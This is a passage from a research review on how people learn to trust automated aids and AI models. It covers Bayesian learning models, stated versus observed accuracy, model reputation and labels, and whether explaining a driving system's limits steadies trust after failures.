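The 0.949 comes from trials selected because the estimate changed, and this selection can make a slow learner look faster. The figure therefore doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly whenever they learn at all. Imagine a participant who starts at 70% with *S* = 10, always moves their belief by half the Bayesian amount, and reports it to the nearest 5%. After a success, their belief rises to 71.4% and they still report 70%. After a failure, it falls to 66.8% and they report 65%. Only the failure changes the report. That change is 5 points and the Bayesian change is 6.4,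 so this person seems to update at 79% of the Bayesian rate when their true rate is 50%. Several small changes in belief can also build up before a report moves, and the whole change is then attributed to the latest outcome.

Whether the changes look Bayesian also depends on the strength of the prior. When an estimate did move, it moved about 19% of the way towards the outcome. On the first trial, that would be correct for someone whose prior carried as much weight as about four outcomes. For someone whose prior carried as much weight as ten, it would be about twice the correct amount, and the excess would be even greater later in the task.

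An unchanged answer does not prove that a person learned nothing. They may have rounded their estimate or thought the change too small to report. People were more likely to change their estimates after more surprising outcomes, as one would expect if they were paying attention. For someone who expected the assistant to be right 80% of the time, the fitted odds of changing the estimate were about 2.2 times as high after an error as after a success.

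However, some people seem to have ignored useful evidence. Participants who never changed an estimate in any task saw outcomes about as surprising as the other participants did. At the start of a task, their estimates were off by an average of 29.5 percentage points, compared with 30.5 for the others, so they were not accurate enough to justify leaving them unchanged. By the end, the others had reduced their average error to 21.1 points, while theirs was still 29.5. Their private beliefs may have improved, but this didn't show in the estimates they gave.

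### How much do people differ?

In the vessel task, one learning rule clearly fit better than all the others for 83% of students. Among these students, the best-fitting rule was one of the two delta rules for 26% to 61%, depending on the group. It was Bayesian learning with equal weights for only 0% to 9%, and no learning for 7% to 47%.

No learning was most common in the small-drop group, where it best described 47% of these students. In that group, the aid was 90% reliable except during 40 decisions, when it was 70% reliable. A student who believed the instructions and always answered 90% would have been exactly right for three quarters of the session. Unchanging estimates are therefore much weaker evidence of inattention in this group than they would be in a group whose aid kept switching between 95% and 55% reliability.

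Other students did learn, but differently. The "if it ain't broke" rule best described up to 37% of students, who reacted little to the latest outcome but adjusted to longer-term changes. The two-kernel rule best described students who reacted strongly to the latest outcome and adjusted more weakly to longer-term changes.

The AI-assistant data show a similar mixture. Biswas and colleagues tested which of 13 rules best described each series of estimates. A rule with no learning fit best for 35.5% of the series, and one with different learning rates for good and bad news fit best for 26.1%. The standard Bayesian formula was best for only 0.9%. It predicted that estimates would stay the same on about 5% of trials, but they did so on about 67%.

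With only ten trials per task, these classifications are unreliable. When the researchers simulated people who followed a known rule, the comparison correctly identified no learning in 60% of cases, the good-and-bad-news rule in 40%, and several other rules much less often. BIC also favours no learning in short series because this rule has no adjustable values, and ten estimates provide little evidence to justify adding any.

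The tendency to give flat answers was partly stable across tasks. No learning was the best description of all three tasks for 42 of the 240 participants, compared with about eight expected if the tasks were independent of each other. But another 73 participants fell into this category in only one or two tasks, so the tendency is not a fixed trait. AI literacy, need for cognition and propensity to trust automation did not reliably predict it.

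Chung and Yang (2024) studied trust ratings in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* and reached a much more favourable conclusion about Bayesian learning. They had 130 people keep a drifting circle on target while looking for threats in photographs from drones. An automated detector helped with the photographs and was right 62% to 70% of the time. After each of 100 trials, participants learned whether the detector had been right and rated their trust in it. Chung and Yang classified 91 participants as "Bayesian decision makers", 25 as "disbelievers", who had very low trust, and 14 as "oscillators", whose trust fluctuated widely.

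The results differ from those of the vessel task largely because the studies defined "Bayesian" differently. Chung and Yang used a version of the beta-binomial formula in which the weights given to successes and failures could vary from person to person. They also readjusted the formula to each person's ratings during the session, and did not test it against other rules. The average fitted values for the Bayesian group imply a prior equivalent to well over 100 outcomes. With those values and a detector that is right 66% of the time, trust would rise from 64% to only about 66% over the whole session. Strickland and colleagues might well have classified someone with those values as not learning in their comparison.

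The formula fitted the disbelievers almost as well as the Bayesian group. The disbelievers stood out mainly for their low trust, and in their average fitted values a failure weighed about 15 times as much as a success. They also checked the photographs themselves on 78% of trials, against 51% for the Bayesian group, and were worse at keeping the circle on target.

Chung and Yang tried to predict a person's group from seven characteristics, including extraversion, neuroticism and expectations of automation. Their method was right for 70% of the people in a test sample. But 91 of the 130 participants, also 70%, were in the Bayesian group, so assigning everyone to that group should be about as accurate. The method's advantage may be that it identifies some of the less common types. The study shows that people differ a good deal, but it doesn't show that one can predict how a particular person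 will learn.

### Slow learning and strong reactions

These differences between people help explain how a group can react strongly to single outcomes yet learn slowly on average. Suppose half the people in a group move their estimates 20% of the way towards each outcome and the other half never change theirs. If a system's reliability drops from 95% to 55%, the learners' average estimate will be close to 55% after 20 outcomes, while the others will still say 95%. The group average will stay near 75% however long the experiment lasts. From that average alone, it will look as though people in general stopped learning halfway.

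Participants may have repeated their estimates of the AI assistant so often because answering took effort. They gave four ratings after every trial, or 120 in all, and repeating the previous answer was an easy way to get through them. In the vessel task, by contrast, the slider returned to 50% each time, so students had to move it even to repeat their last estimate. Strickland and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Gallistel and others in which the slider stayed where the participant had left it. Estimates tended to change in occasional steps, which later researchers attributed partly to the effort saved by leaving the slider alone.

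The same constant learning rate can be too slow in a short task and too fast in a long one, because the Bayesian learning rate falls with every outcome. With *S* = 10, someone with a constant rate of 0.03 learns too slowly for the first 20 or so outcomes and too quickly after that. Over ten trials, they would update at a little under half the Bayesian rate. By the end of 160 trials with a system that never changed, they would be reacting too strongly to each outcome. The ten-trial figure is similar to the half rate in the AI-assistant experiment, but this may be a coincidence, since most estimates there did not change and the rest often jumped.

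The benchmark also assumes that the system stays the same. That was true of the simulated assistant within each task, although participants may not have known it. In the vessel task, reliability usually changed, so a student who departed from equal weighting was not necessarily making a mistake.

There is good evidence that most people weigh some outcomes more than others, and that many reported estimates stay the same after new evidence. The evidence is weaker on how much people's private beliefs change when their reported estimates do not. Researchers could test this by having the same people judge a system over a long series of outcomes and paying them for accurate estimates. They could also vary whether the slider returns to a neutral position before each estimate. If unchanged estimates became rare when people were paid for accuracy and repeating an answer saved no effort, much of the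 apparent failure to learn would come from how people report their beliefs.

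## What happens when experience contradicts what people were told?

If people are slow to revise their estimates of a system's reliability, a wrong figure in a brochure could mislead them long after they start using the system. *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use* (Barg-Walkow and Rogers, 2016) tested how long such a figure influences people. Participants worked on two tasks at once with an automated aid that was 75% reliable. The researchers told one group that the aid was 90% reliable, another 75%, and a third 60%. One experiment lasted two days and the other four.

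Before using the aid, participants expected it to be as reliable as they had been told. After the first day, the estimates of the group told 90% no longer differed from the aid's true reliability of 75%. The group told 60% kept underestimating it throughout both experiments, including on the fourth day.

Barg-Walkow and Rogers nevertheless found few differences in how the groups used the aid. They measured both compliance, which means acting when an aid raises an alarm, and reliance in the narrow sense of carrying on while it is silent. Use generally stayed the same or increased with experience.

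People with different expectations of an aid's accuracy can behave the same way if both expectations are above the accuracy at which the aid becomes worth using. If that threshold is 50%, people who expect 60% and people who expect 90% should both use the aid. If more harmful errors raise the threshold to 70%, someone who still expects 60% should reject an aid that would have helped. The effect on use may therefore not stay small in tasks where errors do more harm.

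Some descriptions do change behaviour at first. In *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, a report for the tractor maker Deere & Company, Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009) varied the description of an automated aid that younger and older adults then used to receive packages and dispatch trucks in a simulated warehouse. Even subtle differences between the descriptions affected how much people depended on the aid. The effect lasted through some successes and failures and then apparently disappeared, as participants began to rely on the errors they had seen when the aid raised an alarm. The two age groups behaved similarly, although older adults depended on the aid more. A description may thus stop influencing people's behaviour while it still influences their opinion.

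### Stated and observed accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) studied the same conflict on a larger scale. In the first experiment, 1,994 people read descriptions of 40 speed dates and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. After each prediction, they saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Some had read that the model was right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of cases in a large data set, and others had read nothing about its accuracy. Everyone saw the same model predictions. Halfway through, they saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80%.

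Before that screen, people followed the model more often if they had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate. Those who had read no accuracy figure behaved much like those who had read 60% or 70%. The next table shows how much of the variation between people the stated accuracy explained. Switching means adopting the model's prediction after first disagreeing with it.

| Measure | Before the feedback screen | After it |
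|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Switching | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Self-reported trust | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The drop in the share of variation overstates how much influence the stated figure lost, because that share depends on the square of the differences between groups. If people within each group varied as much as before, the differences shrank to a little under half their earlier size. In the beta-binomial formula, 20 outcomes would shrink them that much if the prior were equivalent to about 16 outcomes. This comparison is rough, because following a model is not the same as estimating its accuracy, but it suggests that people gave 20 recent cases at least as much weight as a test on a large data set.

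Yin and colleagues think this may be sensible when the test cases differ a lot from the new ones, but warn that 20 cases can also lead people to distrust an accurate model. The self-reports are weaker evidence than the behaviour, because people rated their trust for both halves of the experiment at the end, when they knew how the model had done.

Disappointing performance did not necessarily reduce trust. People who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate and then saw it score 80% agreed with it slightly more often afterwards, as did every other group. The screen had also shown participants their own results, and only 68 of the 1,994 had matched or beaten the model, so even when the model fell short of its stated accuracy, it had usually done better than the person using it.

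In a second experiment with 757 people, the stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and the model got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 cases right. After the perfect performance, people who had read the 60% figure still switched to the model's predictions less often than people who had read the 90% figure. After the poor performance, the stated accuracy made no significant difference (*p* = .52).

The perfect performance contradicted the 60% claim about as strongly as the poor one contradicted the 90% claim. A 60% accurate model would get 20 out of 20 right about once in 27,000 attempts, and a 90% accurate model would get 11 or fewer right about once in 17,000. Yet being told 60% still made people less willing to follow a model that had performed perfectly, whereas being told 90% did not make them more willing to follow one that had performed badly. Barg-Walkow and Rogers found a similar asymmetry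 between groups told 60% and 90%.

However, stated accuracy can still affect trust after people see how a model performs. In a third experiment with 1,042 people, the stated accuracy was either 50% or 90%, and it affected trust even when people had seen the model get only 55% right. Yin and colleagues suspect that the wider gap between the stated accuracies made their effect easier to detect.

### Accuracy figures and displayed confidence

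Many models also attach a confidence score to each prediction. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) added such scores to the speed-dating task. They assigned 1,224 people to models with a stated accuracy of 60% or 90%, an observed accuracy of 55% or 95% on the first 20 cases, and confidence scores below or above 0.8.

The table shows how much each kind of information mattered after people had seen the model's results. The values are Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation.

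| Measure | Observed accuracy, 95% vs 55% | Stated accuracy, 90% vs 60% | Confidence, high vs low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that predictions were right | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Agreement | 0.35 | 0.15 | no clear effect |
| Switching | 0.75 | 0.19 | no clear effect |
| Self-reported trust | 0.77 | 0.10 (uncertain) | no clear effect |

The two values of observed accuracy were 40 percentage points apart, compared with 30 for stated accuracy, which gives observed accuracy an advantage in this comparison. Even per percentage point, observed accuracy had about three times the effect on switching. Confidence scores changed what people said about individual predictions but not how often they followed those predictions. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people used the score as an anchor because the question about their belief used the same 0-to-1 scale.

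Rechkemmer and Yin also tested whether the effect of stated accuracy depended on observed accuracy. A high stated accuracy increased switching and self-reported trust only if the model had also performed well. This may be because participants' own first predictions were right 53.6% of the time in the first half, so they had little reason to follow a model that was right 55% of the time, whatever its stated accuracy. When a model is right 95% of the time, there is much more room for its stated accuracy to influence how often people switch to its prediction.

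### Reading a probability and sampling one

In studies of choices between gambles, people respond differently to a probability they read than to one they learn from outcomes, a difference psychologists call the description-experience gap. People who read that a bad outcome has a 5% chance tend to act as if it were more likely than that, while people who learn by sampling tend to act as if it were less likely. Small samples are part of the reason, since ten draws from a gamble with a 5% chance of a loss contain no loss about 60% of the time.

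For automation, the gap implies that a user who reads about a rare failure may be more cautious than one who has used the system many times without seeing it. *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (Chen, Mishler and colleagues, 2018) examined whether description and experience also differ when errors are common. In two experiments, people used an automated detector to help them recognise phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages that imitate trustworthy ones. The researchers varied the detector's reliability, whether participants read a description of it, and whether they received feedback.

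In the phishing task, feedback brought people's trust closer to the detector's actual reliability, both in what they reported and in how they used the detector. A description raised only reported trust, so it seems to have changed people's opinion of the detector but not their use of it. This differs somewhat from gambling experiments, where both kinds of information affect choices but in different directions.

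A description may also raise trust because people like being informed, whatever the description contains. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people used an automated system for recognising targets. Those who were told its false-alarm rate trusted it more than those who were not, but they trusted it no more when the rate was low than when it was high. The system's overall reliability was the same at both rates, so people may have been right to treat them alike.

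In the speed-dating task, by contrast, the stated figure did affect behaviour, possibly because Yin and colleagues repeated it with every prediction, which made it hard to forget. Their participants also never found out which individual predictions were right. They only saw a percentage on a screen after 20 cases, so the experiment compared two descriptions, one of a large test and one of recent performance. Someone who watched 20 successes and failures one at a time might weigh them differently, especially if the last few were failures.

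### Reputation, labels and media coverage

Users of current AI systems more often see a model's name and reputation than a single accuracy figure. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with one of six GPT and Claude models. A web page first introduced the model, sometimes under the name of a better or worse one from the same family, so someone might read about GPT-5 and then use GPT-3.5. They wrote prompts for an image, drafted a message applying for a sales job, and made up funny phrases from sets of initials.

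Before use, people with an oversold model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and people with an undersold one rated it at 4.79. After the three tasks, the oversold group had lowered its ratings and the undersold group had raised them. The oversold group's ratings were still higher, even though it had used weaker models on average (the best model in the family could not be oversold). Those weaker models account for part of the fall in the group's ratings, but a further analysis that adjusted for this still found an effect of the description.

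The result casts doubt on the advice to promise little and deliver more. The undersold models gained the most from use but still ended with lower ratings. A company that measured only how pleasantly surprised its users were would miss the lower final ratings.

The description did not significantly affect the quality of what people produced, but it did affect how they worked. In the task with initials, people with an oversold model sent more and shorter messages, and their final phrases were closer to the model's own wording. Changes in ratings depended on whether the model had met people's expectations and whether they felt more capable, and hardly at all on the quality of the results. People may still have cared about quality. GPT-5 graded the results, and its grades agreed only modestly with those of human judges, so users may reasonably have judged quality differently.

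An "AI" label alone seems to have less lasting influence. von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary mouse. They falsely told the students in one round that AI was predicting their movements, and in another that it was also adapting to signals from their bodies. The students expected to do better with the supposed AI, but their speed, errors, and ratings of workload and usability were about the same as without it.

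Each student clicked 225 times per round, so they had plenty of opportunity to notice that the mouse behaved normally. But the students answered different questions before and after use, first about how well they expected to do compared with the other rounds, and then about how demanding the task was and how usable they found the mouse. They may therefore have kept believing that the AI was helping. With 28 people, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

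Media coverage can set expectations for a whole category of systems. In *Trust in Automation as a Matter of Media Influence and Experience*, Feldhütter, Gold and colleagues (2016) asked people about highly automated cars before and after they read two newspaper articles and watched a video, and again after a 45-minute drive in a simulator. The coverage gave a balanced account of risks and benefits. During the drive, the car signalled five times for the driver to take over because a broken-down vehicle was blocking the lane. The analysis covered 28 people aged 21 to 28.

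Neither the coverage nor the drive significantly changed trust. Averaged over women and men, trust was 4.9 out of 7 at first and 5.1 after both the coverage and the drive. Expected driving enjoyment rose from 2.6 to 3.1 out of 5 after the coverage and fell to 2.5 after the drive. Feldhütter and colleagues think the video made people associate the automated system with the sporty image of the BMW in it, and that the drive then bored them. Comfort ratings fell after the coverage and did not recover after the drive.

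Trust may have stayed the same because the drive contradicted little of what participants had been told. They had learned about the system's limits and the takeover requests before the first questionnaire, and the neutral articles gave them no strong reason to change their minds. The study also had no group that drove without seeing the coverage. It is better evidence that one drive corrected a specific false impression, that automated driving would be fun.

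### Is the asymmetry real?

The slow recovery of the 60% group could mean that people learn differently from good and bad surprises, but it could also arise if everyone learned in the same way and tended to underestimate automation. Suppose each group treats its stated figure as a prior worth 20 outcomes, and then sees the aid get 45 out of 60 cases right. The beta-binomial formula gives beliefs of 79% for the 90% group, 75% for the 75% group and 71% for the 60% group. If everyone reports 4 points less than they believe, their answers are 75%, 71% and 67%. The 90% group then appears to have corrected all of its error and the 60% group only about half, even though both priors have lost the same share of their influence.

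Some evidence suggests that people generally underestimate imperfect automation. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites several studies in which they did, as did the vessel-classification students. Even the accurately informed users in the study by Morabito and colleagues lowered their ratings slightly after use. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI recommended an answer of "over 21" or "under 21". Its "under 21" recommendations were right 80% of the time, but people who had received extra information estimated 62% and others estimated 58%.

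Testing whether the asymmetry is more than this requires comparing the estimates of the 60% and 90% groups with those of the group told the correct figure, 75%, as well as with the aid's true reliability. If the 75% group also underestimates the aid's reliability, and the 60% and 90% groups' estimates are equally far below and above that group's, the two false figures have had equally lasting effects.

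The false 90% figure was also easier to disprove than the false 60% figure. If an aid gets 30 out of 40 cases right, that result is about 40 times as likely with a reliability of 75% as with 90%, but only about 7 times as likely with 75% as with 60%. An alert user should therefore abandon the 90% claim sooner. This difference can explain a delay in abandoning the 60% claim, but the explanation becomes less convincing the longer people use the aid. A fairer test would compare 60% with about 87%, because the results of a 75% reliable aid would provide evidence against both figures at the same rate.

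### Why might low expectations last?

If a difference remains after these corrections, it could have several explanations. People who expect a poor aid may pay more attention to its errors, or they may use it less and so have fewer chances to see it succeed. Or failures may lower trust more than successes raise it, as Yang and colleagues found for trust ratings. The next table uses invented numbers to show what we would expect under each explanation when people use a 75% reliable aid long enough that their initial expectation no longer has a direct effect.

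| Explanation | Told 60% | Told 75% | Told 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 60% group overlooks a fifth of the successes | 71% | 75% | 75% |
| Half of the 60% group stops using the aid at once and learns nothing more | 68% | 75% | 75% |
| Everyone gives a failure 1.5 times the weight of a success | 67% | 67% | 67% |

Selective attention fits the results of the 60% group, but its prediction for the 90% group is less clear. If people notice mainly what they expect, those who expect a good aid should overlook its errors, and their estimates should stay too high. If errors stand out more when people expect few of them, as *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests, people with high expectations should correct their estimates quickly. The explanation works only if people with low expectations look for confirmation and people with high expectations notice surprises, which is possible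 but rather ad hoc. Asking each group afterwards how many errors the aid made would help test it. If people who expected 60% remember more errors than people who saw the same outcomes with other expectations, attention or memory is at least part of the reason.

Having fewer chances to see the aid succeed is a weak explanation for Barg-Walkow and Rogers's results, because their groups used the aid about equally. In some tasks, people who distrust an aid even get more evidence about it, because they check alarms that others obey. The explanation is more plausible for everyday software, which people can stop using after reading a bad review. If it is correct, opinions should split, with some people keeping their original low estimate and others coming close to the truth. An experiment could test this by showing half the participants every outcome, including those from cases where they had not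 used the aid. If low expectations then disappeared only in that half, a lack of evidence would be the cause.

If people give failures more weight than successes, that can explain why their estimates settle below the true reliability, but not why the groups continue to differ. A person who starts at 90% should eventually reach the same estimate as one who starts at 60%. The first person's estimate would pass through the correct value of 75% on the way down, so a short experiment could mistake a temporary match for a correct belief. With enough further use, that estimate should fall too low. The 90% group's estimates did not do so within four days, though people who learn slowly might need longer.

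High expectations can also last, as they did among people who started with a reliable aid in Holland and Neyedli's experiment. Those people had learned their expectations by using the aid, whereas the 90% group had only been told a figure. People may give up a favourable claim quickly because they suspect it is advertising, and take an unfavourable one more seriously because nobody has an obvious reason to invent it. An experiment could test this by varying who provides the false figure. If people distrust favourable claims from interested parties, they should believe a figure of 90% for longer when it comes from an independent tester than from the manufacturer.

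## Does knowing how a system works and fails steady trust when it fails?

An explanation of a system's limits describes when and why it fails, while an accuracy figure describes only how often it succeeds. A driver who knows only that a car's automation works on 95% of trips can't tell whether a particular failure was typical. If the driver also knows that the car's camera works poorly in fog, they can check whether there was fog. If there was, the failure is no reason to trust the car less on clear days.

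The beta-binomial formula shows how much difference knowing when a system fails can make. Suppose the automation works on 99% of trips in clear weather and 60% of trips in fog, and one trip in ten is foggy, so it works on about 95% of trips overall. One driver expects it to work on 95% of all trips and gives that expectation the weight of 20 observed trips. Another expects 99% in clear weather and 60% in fog, and gives each expectation that same weight. After a failure in fog, the first driver's estimate drops to 90.5% for every trip. The second driver's estimate drops to 57% for fog but stays at 99% for clear weather, so the overall estimate is still almost 95%.

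If the failure happens in clear weather instead, the second driver's overall estimate falls to 91%, nearly as low as the first driver's. An explanation therefore protects trust only when the failure fits it. Drivers who believed fog was the only problem may lose even more trust, because the failure also gives them reason to doubt the explanation.

By this standard, a notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes" is a very vague accuracy figure, not an explanation. It doesn't help users tell errors they should have expected from errors that should worry them.

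### Failures that drivers expected

In two driving-simulator studies from 2019, Kraus and colleagues tested whether an explanation protects trust. In the first, 31 people with an average age of 24 played Tetris on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself along a motorway. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres. Between the second and third ratings, the car prompted them to take over briefly. Just before the fourth rating, the car malfunctioned for 16 of them, giving a signal, slowing down and stopping at the side of the road.

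In the group without a malfunction, trust rose from 4.88 to 5.72 over the drive (*d* = 0.69). The request to take over lowered average trust in the two groups from 5.52 to 5.28, but trust returned to 5.52 after the next manoeuvre.

The second study had 47 participants in four groups and no takeover requests. The researchers told about half of the participants that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors. They also described the car's safe stop to this half in detail and let them experience one during practice. The others learned only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions. The table shows average trust around the time of the malfunction, or at the same point in the drive for groups that had no malfunction.

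| Study and group | People | Before | Right after | One manoeuvre later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, malfunction | 16 | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| 1, no malfunction | 15 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 |
| 2, malfunction, not explained | 11 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| 2, malfunction, explained | 12 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |
| 2, no malfunction, not explained | 13 | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 |
| 2, no malfunction, explained | 11 | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 |

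In both studies, trust fell after an unexplained malfunction and then recovered. The effect was large in the first (partial eta squared 0.51, *p* = .001) and somewhat smaller in the second (0.36, *p* = .039). With an explanation, trust did not fall significantly (0.15, *p* = .199). By the end of the drive, people who had experienced an unexplained malfunction trusted the car about as much as those who had not.

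However, a dip that is significant in one group but not in the other does not show that the groups differ. The published averages and test statistics allow a direct comparison. The dip, measured against the average of the ratings before and after it, was 0.45 points without an explanation and 0.12 with one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −0.1 to 0.8 points, so the explanation may have prevented the whole dip or none of it.

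The questionnaire may also explain part of the dip. It had seven trust questions right after the malfunction and five in the ratings before and after that. Kraus and colleagues suspect that answering more questions made people more critical. Two of the three groups without a malfunction also gave slightly lower ratings at that point.

Comparing the two studies suggests that knowing the reason for the malfunction may have helped more than being familiar with the safe stop. In the first study, everyone had already experienced a malfunction and a safe stop during practice, but nobody had explained the cause. Their trust still fell by 0.63 points when it happened again. But the studies differed in other ways too, including the takeover requests.

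Participants in the first study had also practised taking over, yet a second request near the end of the drive lowered average trust from 5.86 to 5.47, and trust fell further to 5.27 after the car resumed control. People can still lose some trust in a car when it hands back control, even if they knew it sometimes would. The last rating again used the longer questionnaire, and the drive ended too soon to show whether trust would recover.

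Nobody could get hurt in the simulator, and the malfunction ended with the car safely at the roadside. Kraus and colleagues call for studies of repeated and more dangerous malfunctions. Knowing about reflections may do little to steady a driver's trust right after a near miss.

### Detailed or brief instructions

A somewhat larger experiment found less benefit. In *Developing human-machine trust*, Abe, Lee and colleagues (2021) gave 56 drivers either detailed or brief instructions about a simulated, partially automated car. All the drivers learned that the car would sometimes ask them to take over. The detailed instructions also described how the request would look and sound, and explained that heavy fog, heavy rain or a broken sensor could cause it. Jieun Lee's earlier thesis, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), reports the experiment in more detail.

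On the third of four drives, the car gave five seconds' notice before handing over control because of either sudden fog or a malfunction. Trust then fell, but it recovered on the fourth drive, which was faultless. Over the whole experiment, the two kinds of instruction led to almost identical trust (*p* = .99).

That comparison includes all six ratings, most of which came before the failure. How far trust fell is more relevant to whether an explanation steadies it. The falls, on a scale from 0 to 100, were as follows.

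| Instructions | Fall after fog | Fall after malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Brief | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Across both kinds of failure, trust fell by an average of 2.1 points with detailed instructions and 5.1 with brief ones. The 3-point difference is in the same direction as the results from Kraus and colleagues, but its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from about −2 to 8.

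The contrast between the groups was also weak. Drivers given brief instructions already knew that they might have to take over, and those who met the fog could see a likely reason for the request, so an explanation would have added little.

### What does experience correct?

Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave some people wrong descriptions of an adaptive cruise control system. The experiment also forms part of Beggiato's thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*. Fifty-one people drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks, using the same system each time. A third had read a correct description of it, another third had read an idealised one that left out its problems, and the rest had read one that included problems that never occurred.

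After using the system, both misinformed groups understood it much as the correctly informed group did. People who had read the idealised description learned about the problems by running into them, while those who had been warned of too many problems gradually stopped believing in the ones they never encountered.

Trust rose steadily in the correctly informed group. It also rose in the group with too many warnings, though from a lower starting point. In the group with the idealised description, trust fell over the three drives and did not recover, even though the wrong belief disappeared.

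This experiment is the best evidence that knowing about failures in advance steadies trust, because all three groups used the same system on the same road. The correctly informed drivers encountered the problems that the idealised description had left out, and their trust still grew. But with only 17 people in each group and three drives, the experiment could not show whether the drivers given the idealised description would eventually have regained their trust.

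That group may have lost trust because the problems surprised them or because they felt misled by the description. The unprepared drivers in the studies by Kraus and colleagues were surprised but not misled, and their trust recovered within minutes, which fits the explanation that the cruise-control group felt misled. But the drivers in those studies experienced only one malfunction during the main drive, whereas the cruise-control drivers encountered the same problems each time they drove. Including a group that received no description would help distinguish between the two explanations.

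The experiment also measured attention, using a visual search task that participants did on a screen while driving. They worked more slowly on the task when they expected trouble on the road. Correctly informed drivers slowed down on it when a situation arose that the system might not handle, but drivers given the idealised description did so only after they had met such a situation once. They were unprepared the first time, so on a real road, learning from experience could be too late.

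### Limits that never come up

What drivers read about a limit beforehand should keep influencing them for as long as they haven't encountered it, however long they have used the system. If a limit matters on one trip in 500, about 67% of drivers will not have encountered it after 200 trips. When these drivers first encounter it, they depend on something they may have read months earlier.

People tend to forget this information. The drivers who had read about problems that never occurred paid less attention in the corresponding situations by their second drive. In the on-road study by Beggiato and colleagues, where the owner's manual was correct, drivers also forgot real limits they had not encountered. The two cases look alike to a driver, because in both the warning has never come true. But a driver who forgets a true warning is no better prepared than one who never read the manual.

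People seem to discount a warning after any uneventful driving, perhaps because such driving leaves them with a general impression that nothing goes wrong. But discounting a warning is reasonable only after driving in the conditions it describes.

Beggiato's thesis recommends reminding drivers of the system's limits from time to time, for example on the car's display. Reminders would be most useful for limits that are rare and dangerous, since drivers soon discover the common ones.

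Owners of ordinary cars have similar gaps in their knowledge. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences* covers 39 experienced drivers who had recently bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. It recommends that training focus on the system's limitations, which drivers often understand less well than the rest of the system, even though knowing them matters more in unusual situations.

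Forgetting a system's limits can be dangerous even if trust doesn't change. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, studied 26 drivers, some of whom already used adaptive cruise control. When the system failed, these users' reactions depended on how well they understood it rather than how much they trusted it. A trust questionnaire may therefore miss much of the benefit of a good explanation.

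### Trust in a car that handles one hazard in five

Steady trust is only desirable if the system deserves it, and an explanation might reassure people about a bad system. In *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2018) recruited 56 people for a simulator study, and 48 finished. Participants sat in the passenger seat of a driverless car for about ten minutes, holding an emergency stop button. On each run, the car met five hazards, such as a pedestrian suddenly stepping in front of it. A less capable car could handle one of the five, and a more capable car four.

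Thirty-three people made two runs in the same kind of car and, before the second, heard an explanation that covered causes as well as rules. For example, they learned that the car had trouble in fog, that the manufacturer had saved money on the camera, and that cheap cameras recognise objects poorly in fog, rain, snow or bright light.

| | Less capable car, 21 people | More capable car, 12 people |
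|---|---|---|
| Trust before the explanation | 32% | 54% |
| Trust after it | 65% | 71% |
| Needless stops before | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Needless stops after | 2.7 | 1.4 |

The effect on trust was large (partial eta squared 0.52). Khastgir and colleagues conclude that informing drivers about a system's safety limits helps them calibrate their trust. But the difference in trust between the car that handled four hazards and the car that handled one fell from 22 points before the explanation to 5 after it. If trust matched ability, people should have trusted the less capable car much less.

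The wording of the question may explain this result. The researchers defined trust in the system partly as confidence that "it does what it says on the box". A car with a bad camera that fails in fog behaves as the explanation led people to expect. Participants may have been rating how well the description fitted the car, and both descriptions fitted well.

Accidents may also have affected the ratings. All 21 people in the less capable car had an accident that ended their first run, and they rated their trust soon afterwards. Only about 8 of them had an accident on the second run. People probably give a higher rating after a safe drive than after a crash, whether or not anyone has explained the camera to them.

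Practice is another possible reason for the change, because people always got the explanation before their second run, when they had already met at least some of the hazards. A control group of 15 made two runs without an explanation, and its trust did not rise significantly. However, these people switched between the two kinds of car, so nobody in the study rode in the same kind of car twice without an explanation.

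Khastgir and colleagues interpret needless stops as a sign of distrust, so the increase in the less capable car seems to contradict the higher trust ratings. The scoring rules offer a simpler explanation. Participants gained 200 points for a necessary stop, lost 200 for a needless one and lost 10,000 for an accident. If *p* is the probability of an accident without a stop, then stopping was worthwhile on average if

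200*p* − 200(1 − *p*) > −10,000*p*, or *p* > 1.9%.

Anyone who had just learned that the car had a poor camera was right to press the button at the slightest doubt. The second runs also lasted longer because fewer ended in an accident, which left more time for needless stops.

The fall in accidents from 21 to about 8 is the more useful result, although practice may have contributed to it. Most accidents happened because people pressed the button too late. They may have recognised the danger, but an explanation given before the drive could not alert them when they needed to act.

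### Do warnings put people off?

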